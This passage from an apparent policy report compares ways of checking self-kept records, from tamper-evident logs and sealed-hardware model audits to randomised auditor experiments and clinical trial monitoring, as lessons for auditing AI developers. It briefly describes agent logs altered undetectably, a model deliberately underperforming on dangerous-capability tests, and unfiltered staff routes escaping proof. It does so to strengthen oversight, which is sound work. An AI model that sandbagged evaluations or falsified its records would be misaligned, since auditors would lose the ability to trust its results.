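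False reports about AI safeguards may also rarely be discovered, because a missing filter can go years without causing visible harm. In the ratings model, Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate ratings more when they have less reputation to lose and when more investors take ratings at face value. Experiments can test whether real auditors respond this strongly to who pays them. One in Gujarat, India, changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

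### Records that reveal tampering

Cryptography can make self-kept records harder to alter. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Here is a three-entry filter log, with invented two-character fingerprints in place of the much longer real ones:

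| Entry | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, request A, filtered | Entry 1 | 4c |
| 2. 09:01, request B, not filtered | Entry 2 and 4c | e9 |
| 3. 09:02, request C, filtered | Entry 3 and e9 | 17 |

Suppose an engineer changes entry 2 to "filtered". Its fingerprint should now be b3, so the stored e9 reveals the change. But an engineer who controls the whole log can replace e9 with b3 and recalculate the last fingerprint, say as 58, which makes the new chain consistent. The change then shows only if somebody outside the company holds the original last fingerprint, 17.

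The engineer could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. For this reason, *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, recommends that the checker hold both the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) shows how an outsider can hold proof that records existed at a given time and haven't changed since, without seeing them. The company sends a time-stamping service only a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the records, and the service adds the time and signs the result. The service also links each certificate to earlier ones, so to back-date a document it would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. A company could stamp its whole log once a day, but anyone could still edit that day's entries before the stamp.

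Haber and Stornetta saw a particular use for time-stamping documents that later become incriminating. If a company stamps its March log in March, it can't rewrite the log undetected in June, when a journalist asks about a missing filter. But they warned that a time stamp generally shows only that a document was not back-dated. If the filter's software wrote "filtered" next to a request that had skipped the filter, the entry would still receive a valid stamp.

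Missing entries also remain a problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal", and Zhao proves that no cryptography within the log can solve this problem. If a request in March skipped the filter and left no entry, the log, its signatures and its outside time stamps would be the same as if the request had never been made, so an auditor could not detect the omission by testing them.

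Dai and colleagues demonstrated both weaknesses. In 14 runs, they made an agent's software omit the AI model's reply from its record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The software's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. A separate ledger of the messages to and from the model, which the software could not edit, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

In a harder test with rules fixed in advance, comparing records with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed text wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. At those rates, a clean result would lower the estimated chance that a record was altered from 20% to under 1%. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, had dropped some of the model's messages from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

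None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software. The researchers' own ledger relies on an honest operator. They tested that assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. A frontier developer that runs its own model on its own servers is both operator and provider, so it would need another party, such as a cloud company, to keep the second record.

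### Audits inside sealed hardware

Cryptography can also show that a particular test was run on a particular model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads an encrypted set of test questions and the code to run them. The developer never hands its model to the auditor, and it can't train the model to pass the test because it doesn't see the questions in advance.

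After the test, the hardware signs a statement containing the result and the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. The system then publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later talk to the model inside another sealed environment, which loads only a model with the published fingerprint. Each answer comes with signed proof that the audited model produced it.

The prototype ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 100 times slower. Much of the difference came from using general-purpose processors. Newer graphics chips have their own sealed modes, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the added cost of using them at under 7% for a model of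 that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

Another obstacle to audits has shrunk. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described sealed computing as limited to a single graphics chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described Nvidia systems that protect and verify several linked chips together. This makes it more practical to audit larger models, although frontier training runs use thousands of chips.

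These proofs require trust in the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed environments. A genuine signature also doesn't guarantee that the test was a good one. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, the hardware will still certify the low score.

A developer could presumably put its weapons filter in the same sealed environment as the model. Customers could then check for proof that each answer had come through the filter, and they could notice an unfiltered public route because its answers would lack that proof. An unfiltered route used only by staff would be harder to catch, since only people working for the developer could notice that the proof was missing.

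## Randomised experiments on auditors and inspectors

Theory and ordinary inspection records aren't enough to determine how much a client's fee biases an auditor's report. One problem with the records is that regulators tend to visit firms they already suspect, so inspected firms may look worse than the rest simply because of how they were chosen. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning auditors or inspectors at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

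### Gujarat's auditors under the old system

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme, which had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

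Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Since plants paid so much less than this, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

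The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. These backchecks were unannounced, but the auditors knew they were possible. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

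Late in the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors.

### What the backchecks found

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke. Backchecks found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they detected only about 12% of the violations for this pollutant. Most of their readings also fell just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

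Auditors did somewhat better on other pollutants, and much better under the new system. The second row here is calculated from the paper's regression results:

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: backchecks | New system: auditors | New system: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings over the limit, all pollutants | 16% | 44% | 33% | 39% |

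For every 100 violations that the backchecks indicated, auditors in the old system reported about 35, and auditors in the new system about 85.

Appointments may explain part of the original gap without any dishonesty by the auditors, but they can't explain most of it. Auditors came by appointment, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day, while the backcheckers arrived without notice. Auditors in the new system also made appointments, yet they reported far more violations.

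In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at their other plants, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants. Average concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system influence this estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

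The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, while the rest had barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only when the plants had reason to fear penalties.

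### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, backchecks or pay for accuracy each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Plants could keep choosing lenient auditors if a central fund paid the auditors but plants still selected them. A plant could also pay its auditor on the side if the state assigned auditors but nobody rechecked their work.

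There are hints about two of the parts, accuracy pay and backchecks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant in the old system also reported more accurately at plants in that system. But neither comparison relied on random assignment, so something else could have caused the change.

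The researchers tentatively estimated that the whole package cost $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. They measured only two years, and warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

### More inspections, badly aimed

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested whether the state's own inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting more often. A summary of the same title by J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, gives the sample as 960 plants. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for the treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

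Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses for itself, it visits half of plants less than once a year, but may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted.

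Random selection is still the right way to estimate how common violations are, but it is an inefficient way to find the worst ones. An auditor at an AI company faces the same choice, and also has to rely on the company for much of the information about where to look. It might help to choose some checks at random and aim others at new or unusual ways of accessing the model.

### Village accounts and holes in the road

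The Gujarat studies compare kinds of outside checking. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested how outside audits affected people who kept their own accounts, using 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. A typical project cost about $8,800, and the villagers running it had to account for every rupiah, so their books always balanced.

To find out what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten square holes in it and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. In villages that had not been promised an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing. The prices in the accounts were close to market prices, but the quantities were inflated. Anyone could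 check the price of gravel with a supplier, but checking the quantity required digging up the road.

Olken told a random group of villages, before construction began, that government auditors would definitely come. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Where villages expected an audit, 19% of spending was missing, 8.5 percentage points less than in the others. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058) and shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. When the figures include side works such as culverts, the reduction is about nine points and persists in every version.

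The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had received an early audit did no better than those still waiting for their first.

Much money was still missing even when an audit was certain, because the problems auditors found were rarely enough to punish anyone. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. In 38% of villages, for example, the project team had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the physical work did not predict missing money.

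Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Olken notes that project heads may instead have hired relatives to get better work done, but thinks favouritism somewhat more likely.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings that reviewed the accounts raised attendance by about 40%, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Overall, neither measure reduced missing spending by more than about three percentage points, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers came to defend their own pay. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering them to supporters.

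Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and reached a more favourable view of monitoring by villagers. They found that it had a large effect in villages without an audit, but none where an audit was coming. They argue that people monitor less when they expect the government to do it. If so, an outside audit may replace some of the existing informal scrutiny.

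### The same form, filled in by two different people

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) provides the most direct comparison of self-reporting with outside checking. Telle worked with the Norwegian environment agency in a study of rules about hazardous substances in imported goods, such as toys and electronics. From a list of about 2,000 importers, the agency randomly chose which firms an official would visit and which would audit themselves. Officials filled in a form during their visits, and self-auditing firms filled in the same form and posted it back.

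Between 2008 and 2010 the agency collected 114 forms from visits and 420 from self-audits. It found violations in 54% of the visits and 30% of the self-audits. (In the paper's text, Telle calls this 80% fewer, but 30 is 44% below 54.) Self-audits revealed about 56% of the firms with violations if the officials missed nothing, and a smaller share if they missed some. Telle adds that firms may have left out violations because they didn't know the rules, so concealment may not explain the whole gap.

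Even so, firms disclosed a larger share of violations in these self-reports than Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. The countries, rules and units differ too much for a direct comparison, but a report signed by an outsider is not necessarily more truthful than one the firm fills in itself. The Norwegian officials had an advantage over Gujarat's auditors because the firms they visited had not chosen them.

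Both kinds of audit also seem to have improved later conduct. Among firms not audited the year before, 41% had a violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit and 12 percentage points lower after a self-audit. Some of the improvement may come from firms learning which answers the agency wanted, since most audits in the study were self-audits.

A letter announcing more frequent audits had no detectable effect. Telle suggests that firms expected only a warning for a first violation, so they had little reason to act until they were caught. In Indonesia, where the promise of an audit did have an effect, the auditors presented their findings at a public village meeting.

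### Injuries in California

The Californian study measured harm instead of violations. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales.

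This is good evidence that inspections by a body the employer doesn't choose can prevent harm. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the hazards that the inspectors missed. An equivalent study of AI developers would lack an outcome to count, because the catastrophes that safety frameworks address are much rarer than workplace injuries.

### Backchecks for AI developers

Pollution is easy to backcheck because a second engineer can measure it cheaply and the law sets a numerical limit for each pollutant. Some claims about AI safeguards are almost as easy to check. For example, a second team could repeat an auditor's comparison of a filter's log with a cloud provider's records, though it would need records from the same days, because the developer might have changed the filter since the audit. Much else in a safety framework has no agreed measurement, so two competent, honest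 reviewers could disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough.

There are also very few frontier developers. Suppose a government took the six companies in the White House accord, assigned auditors to three at random, and let the other three choose their own. There are only 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so even if the three with assigned auditors had the most accurate reports, that result would arise by chance one time in 20. Researchers could get more data by randomising within companies, for example by assigning different auditors to several hundred individual controls.

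Assigning auditors at random may also be less practical than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms competed and each visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a complicated business. They expect reputation to keep auditors more honest in markets with a few large firms, but add that recent American history shows reputation alone isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

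The Illinois audit law, which lets developers choose and pay their auditors, resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one. It doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's tests, and it lacks even Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same audit firm. Illinois could add such backchecks without changing who pays, but they might achieve little by themselves, because a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

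## Clinical trial records and the experiments on how to check them

People who check a clinical trial have to work from records that someone made at the time, because they can't repeat a patient's old blood test the way Gujarat's engineers could remeasure a chimney. People who check an AI developer's past conduct are mostly in the same position. Drug regulators have written detailed rules for such records, and researchers have run several experiments on how best to check them.

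### From the clinic to the regulator

Suppose a nurse measures a trial patient's blood pressure at 150 and writes it in the patient's notes. The notes are the source document, meaning the first record of the data. Clinic staff copy the reading onto a case report form, which is often electronic, and send it to the sponsor, the company or university responsible for the trial. The sponsor calculates the trial's results from the forms. If a form shows 135, the error goes into the results, and someone has to compare the form with the notes to find it.

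ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) governs this chain. Drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards through ICH, and good clinical practice is its standard for trials on people. The guideline's principles and main annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, and a second annex follows on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

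Source records should meet the ALCOA criteria: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The guideline adds that they should be complete. For the blood pressure reading, the ALCOA criteria mean that a stranger can tell who took it and can read the number, that the nurse wrote it down during the visit, that the page is the first record or a faithful copy, and that the machine showed 150. Anyone who corrects the reading must leave the old value visible. Electronic systems do this with an audit trail, which automatically logs each change, who made it and when.

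An audit trail, like a time stamp, can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If a nurse invents a reading during the visit and signs it, the record's only fault is that it's inaccurate, and nobody can tell that from the page alone.

Under the guideline, sponsors should also not take exclusive control of the data that clinics enter, because the sponsors could then change it unnoticed. The clinics keep the source records, so people at both the clinic and the sponsor would normally have to cooperate to alter a result without leaving a mismatch.

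Monitors who work for the sponsor, as employees or contractors, do most of the checking. They visit clinics and compare the forms with the source documents, a task called source data verification. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is closer to a second-party check than a third-party one, since the sponsor is in effect the clinic's customer. The sponsor wants records that will satisfy a regulator, but it also wants its drug to succeed, so it may be less eager to pursue errors that favour the drug.

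Government inspectors can demand the same records that monitors check. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes how officials from the FDA, the American drug regulator, spend several days at a clinic checking that staff followed the protocol (the trial's written plan) and that patients consented. They may also compare hospital notes with the data the sponsor received. The FDA made 644 such inspections in the 2013 fiscal year and put about 2% of them in its most serious category. It typically excludes data from the sites in that category when it judges a drug.

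### Checking everything or checking a sample

Many sponsors used to have monitors verify every entry for every patient. In risk-based monitoring, which is cheaper, monitors concentrate on the most important data and on the sites where they expect problems.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes the ADAMON experiment, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either risk-adapted or extensive on-site monitoring. In the risk-adapted group, monitors focused on consent and key data, and checked much of the key data for only a sample of patients. Auditors from other institutions, who did not know which approach a site had received, then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They counted only major problems that nobody had corrected, such as a treatment error that affected a patient's safety.

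OPTIMON, a French experiment, made a similar comparison and analysed 759 participants at 68 sites. Klatte (2022) reports its results in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*.

The third experiment took place inside START, a large international HIV trial. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, randomly assigned 196 sites to annual monitoring visits or no routine visits. At all the sites, statisticians monitored incoming data from a central office and local staff checked their own records twice a year.

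| Experiment and what it counted | More on-site checking | Less on-site checking | Cost of the extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON: patients with a major problem still uncorrected | 64.2% | 59.2% | 2.7 times as much time on site |
| OPTIMON: participants with a major problem still uncorrected | 34% | 40% | 2.7 to 3.4 times the monitoring cost |
| START: participants with a problem that checkers found | 6.4% | 3.8% | Over $2 million |

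In ADAMON, full checking looks worse than risk-based checking only because the two groups contained different mixtures of trials. Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference when they compared sites within each trial. Full checking could have lowered the share of patients with a major problem by at most 8.2 percentage points.

The researchers had expected major problems in 5–10% of patients and found them in 18–99%, depending on the trial. They attributed much of this to protocols with needlessly complicated rules, which checking cannot fix. Many of the problems were also less serious than "major" suggests. The most common consent problem was a missing, late or wrongly written date beside the signature, and the auditors found no sign that any patient had joined a trial unknowingly.

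OPTIMON is less reassuring about risk-based checking. It was designed to accept this cheaper method if it was no more than 11% worse than full checking. The estimate was 8% worse, but the margin of error extended to 22%, so the method did not pass. The largest difference was in eligibility, meaning whether a patient should have been in the trial. Under risk-based checking, 12% of participants had an uncorrected eligibility problem, compared with 6% under full checking. Uncorrected consent problems were less common under risk-based checking (7%, compared with 10%), probably because that group had a remote check of consent forms.

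Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, combined the results of ADAMON and OPTIMON and found uncorrected problems 1.03 times as common under risk-based checking as under the more expensive method. Cochrane is "moderately certain" that risk-based checking is not inferior. That seems generous, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.33, so problems could be a third more common. Klatte, who led the review, accepts that formal proof would need more studies.

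### How many problems the monitors found

A higher figure is better in START, unlike in the other two experiments, because START counted the problems that checkers found rather than those that remained. Since the researchers assigned sites at random, both groups probably had about the same number of real problems. Central checks and self-checks therefore found roughly 59% of what the same checks found with yearly visits added (3.8 divided by 6.4). If the visits also missed some problems, the true detection rate was lower. The 59% is close to the 56% of violators that self-audits revealed among Norwegian importers, though this may be a coincidence.

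Visits found problems in about 55 more participants than the other group's rate would predict, at a cost of around $37,000 per additional participant. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that visits had limited value for the trial, because there was no fraud in either group and the additional problems were mostly late reports and consent paperwork. The exception was eligibility violations, which the checkers found in 12 participants at visited sites and only one at the others. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports a much lower cost of $166 per documented finding across 43 studies, though many of those findings were administrative.

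ADAMON gives a better estimate of how often monitors detect problems, at least for consent. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent records of 1,402 patients, and one or both found a problem for 508 of them. The monitors had found 432 of these, or 85%. The real rate is probably somewhat lower, since both groups could have missed the same problem. Monitoring also led to repairs. In 69% of the cases where monitors had reported a problem, the auditors no longer found one.

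Gujarat's auditors, by comparison, reported about 12% of violations for particulates. A missing signature is much easier to spot than a false pollution reading, so comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of auditors against monitors. Another difference is that the factory paid its own auditor, whereas the sponsor pays a monitor to check somebody else's clinic.

Full checking did seem to improve the reporting of serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions. Among the events that clinics had reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported at the end under full checking and 31% under risk-based checking. Patients who joined later had no fewer problems than those who joined early, so neither method seemed to prevent new mistakes. Brosteanu and colleagues add that sponsors in some of the trials reacted weakly to what their monitors told them.

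A smaller French study tested source data verification alone. According to Klatte, researchers checked the records of 126 participants in two ways, once verifying every entry and once verifying only key items. After the shorter check, 1.47% of all entries still differed from the fully verified version, as did 0.78% of the key entries. The shorter check took 140 hours instead of 317, but it left so many queries for data managers that it cost €3,081 more overall. The study treated the fully verified version as free of errors, so it can't show what full verification missed.

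### Finding the bad sites from a distance

Risk-based checking depends on knowing where the risks are. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested whether trial teams could identify risky sites from data they already held. Their study, TEMPER, covered three British cancer trials. The teams flagged sites with warning signs such as late forms, missing entries or unusual numbers of adverse events. The researchers paired each flagged site with an unflagged one of similar size and age, and monitors visited both.

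The warning signs barely helped to identify sites with serious problems. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the 42 flagged sites and 81% of the 42 unflagged ones, a difference that could easily be chance. More than half of the major findings concerned re-consent, where clinics had been slow to ask patients to agree again after small changes in the information about side effects. Without those findings, the figures were 86% and 60%, a clear difference. A committee that did not know which sites the teams had flagged recommended this second analysis before anyone had seen the results, so it deserves some weight. But even in that analysis, most of the unflagged sites had a serious problem that the central office did not know about.

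Another study that Klatte describes, of a single large trial, had more success. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 sites that statistical checks had flagged, and at only two of nine comparison sites. The warning signs may have worked better because the team had designed them for that trial. Cochrane combined the two studies and estimated that flagged sites were 1.83 times as likely to have a major finding, but the confidence interval, 0.51 to 6.55, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

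The central office may be limited mainly by how little it collects. Klatte cites a follow-up analysis of TEMPER in which researchers judged that a central office could in theory have detected or prevented 98% of the findings, but it would need more than the usual forms. To catch an unsigned consent form, for example, the office has to receive a copy of it.

### Summaries and raw data

The strongest evidence for looking at raw records comes from a medical journal. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. For 153, he had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the rest, he had only the manuscript, with its averages and totals, and supporting documents such as protocols.

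Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without. Carlisle counted copied figures, impossible values, duplicated blocks of numbers and wrong calculations as false, whether or not the authors knew about them. Carlisle classed 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of the others as "zombies", meaning that their false data were bad enough to ruin the trial.

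Those figures exaggerate the effect of seeing the raw data, because the journal did not choose at random which authors to ask. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets mainly for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal asked for them routinely, but only from authors in seven countries that submitted many trials.

Comparing the periods before and after the new policy is fairer. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials before it and 29% after it. A change in where submissions came from doesn't explain the rise, because in the seven countries alone the share rose from under 7% to about 40%, according to the counts in Carlisle's paper. Submissions could still have become worse for other reasons, and Carlisle was presumably getting better at spotting problems, but either seems unlikely to account for most of a sixfold rise in a few years.

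The other weakness is that a single person judged every trial, usually knowing who had written it. Carlisle admits he was less inclined to trust authors who had submitted a zombie before. But some judgements were easy. In one case, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Invented numbers tend to contain patterns that are visible in a spreadsheet but hidden by averages. One trial went through five revisions and into print before the journal asked for its data. When Carlisle sorted the spreadsheet's 536 rows by age, height and weight, copied blocks appeared. Of the trials in which Carlisle found false data, 84% passed a statistical test on their published averages at the threshold another leading journal had used. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, similarly found that identifying a problematic trial often depends on individual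 patient data, which is frequently unavailable after publication.

Some AI laws rely on summaries, such as those California receives about risks from internal use of AI models. If these summaries resemble trial manuscripts, a careful reader will find few of the false ones.

At least 24 of the trials found to contain false data were still published later, 21 of them in other journals. *Anaesthesia* could reject a paper but had no power to inspect a hospital's files. It had to ask the authors' employers to investigate, and getting them to do so was very difficult.

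### Plans on file before the results

Trial registration lets outsiders check whether researchers reported the outcomes they planned to measure, without any access to the clinic. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the trial in a public registry and state which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they later find no effect on deaths but a small one on headaches, they might present the trial as a study of headaches. Outsiders can detect the switch by comparing the published results with the registry entry, which is dated and which the researchers can't quietly rewrite.

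Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for new trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed guidelines against such switching. They found misreporting in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across the 67 trials they checked, the published articles left out 354 outcomes specified in advance and added 357 others without disclosing it, or about five of each per trial.

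Some of those changes probably had good reasons, and researchers are allowed to change an outcome if they disclose the change. The comparison also only checks one of the researchers' documents against another. It can reveal that they departed from their plan, but a trial with invented patients and unchanged outcomes would pass. Its great advantage is that it needs few resources. Goldacre's team did it without visits, confidential files or anyone's permission.

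Registration also lets outsiders count missing trials, because a trial that was registered but never reported leaves an entry with no results. Klatte cites a study in which 3.9% of industry-sponsored trials had published no results, compared with 23.8% of trials sponsored by academic investigators. The method has limits, since only 91.6% of the industry trials and 74.8% of the academic trials in that study were registered in advance.

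### What inspectors knew and journals did not print

Government inspectors can find problems that neither monitors nor editors have reported, but their findings may not reach anyone else. Seife searched FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 for inspections in the most serious category and tried to match them to published trials. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could identify only 101, and could link specific violations to published articles for 57.

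In 22 of those 57 trials, the FDA had cited researchers for false information. The trials led to 78 articles, three of which mentioned the problems. In most cases the writers seem to have known about them, because inspectors usually hand over their findings within a day, and for 59 of the articles the inspection had ended at least six months before publication. Seife found no later correction or retraction that acknowledged the inspectors' findings. Four years later, according to The Rheumatologist, Seife still knew of no journal that had retracted the affected papers or alerted its readers.

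Some of these omissions may have done little harm, since one bad clinic among hundreds doesn't necessarily change a trial's result, but others clearly mattered. The FDA inspected 16 sites in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and put eight of them in the worst category, for reasons including falsification and the systematic discarding of medical records. It judged the entire study unreliable, but the articles about the trial don't mention the problems. In a trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, a clinic in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that clinic's patients, the trial no longer showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

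Seife's sample shows that readers of the published record may never learn of violations that inspectors find. It can't show how common misconduct is, because it includes only trials in which inspectors had found serious violations.

### What AI developers' safety testing has so far

A safety framework is partly equivalent to a trial registration, because an AI developer publishes it before testing its next model. Anyone can therefore compare model reports with frameworks, as Goldacre's team compared journal articles with registry entries.

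However, a framework doesn't list individual tests, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to register a test before running it. If a company ran a test of dangerous capabilities in ten ways and reported only the most reassuring version, the public would have no list of registered tests to check for the other nine.

The raw records of AI safety tests are less secure than those of a drug trial. A developer that tests its own model is both the clinic and the sponsor, so it may hold the only copy of the results. California's five-year retention rule covers the full versions of published documents, not the transcripts of every test. The equivalent of Carlisle's spreadsheet would be a file with each question, the model's full answer and the score, but a company might have kept only the averages.

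The EU's AI Office has the inspection powers closest to the FDA's, since it can demand documents and sometimes evaluate a model. California's rules on frameworks and incidents include no such power. In Illinois, the developer will choose its own auditor and make the first decision about what to redact from the published report. Seife could not identify most of the trials in the FDA's redacted files, even though a government agency had made the redactions rather than the organisation under inspection.

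## Self-reported data compared with independent measurements

In a drug trial, the clinic and the sponsor each keep a copy of every reading, so a mismatch can expose a changed number. American employers mostly count their own workers' injuries, and factories mostly estimate their own pollution. Regulators rarely have a second record to check these figures against, though researchers later found one for some of them.

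### Injuries missing from the count

US employers must record all but very minor work injuries in a log prescribed by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 165,000 workplaces, which take their answers from the log. Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages, produces separate records.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, obtained both sets for six states and matched individual injuries by details such as name, date and employer. They kept only injuries that cost a worker more than three days of work (seven in New Mexico), because both systems should contain all of these. Minnesota's figures for 1998–2001 show how the method works:

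| | In the compensation files | Not in the compensation files |
|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 75,916 | 41,238 |
| Not in the survey | 36,335 | 19,738 (estimated) |

The survey included 68% of the injuries in the compensation files. If it also included 68% of the injuries that those files missed, then its 117,154 injuries were 68% of a true total of about 173,000. Subtracting the injuries recorded in either source leaves nearly 20,000 that both missed.

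Across the six states, the survey recorded between 51% (New Mexico) and 76% (West Virginia) of these injuries. The compensation files contained 65–93% and were more complete than the survey in every state except Minnesota.

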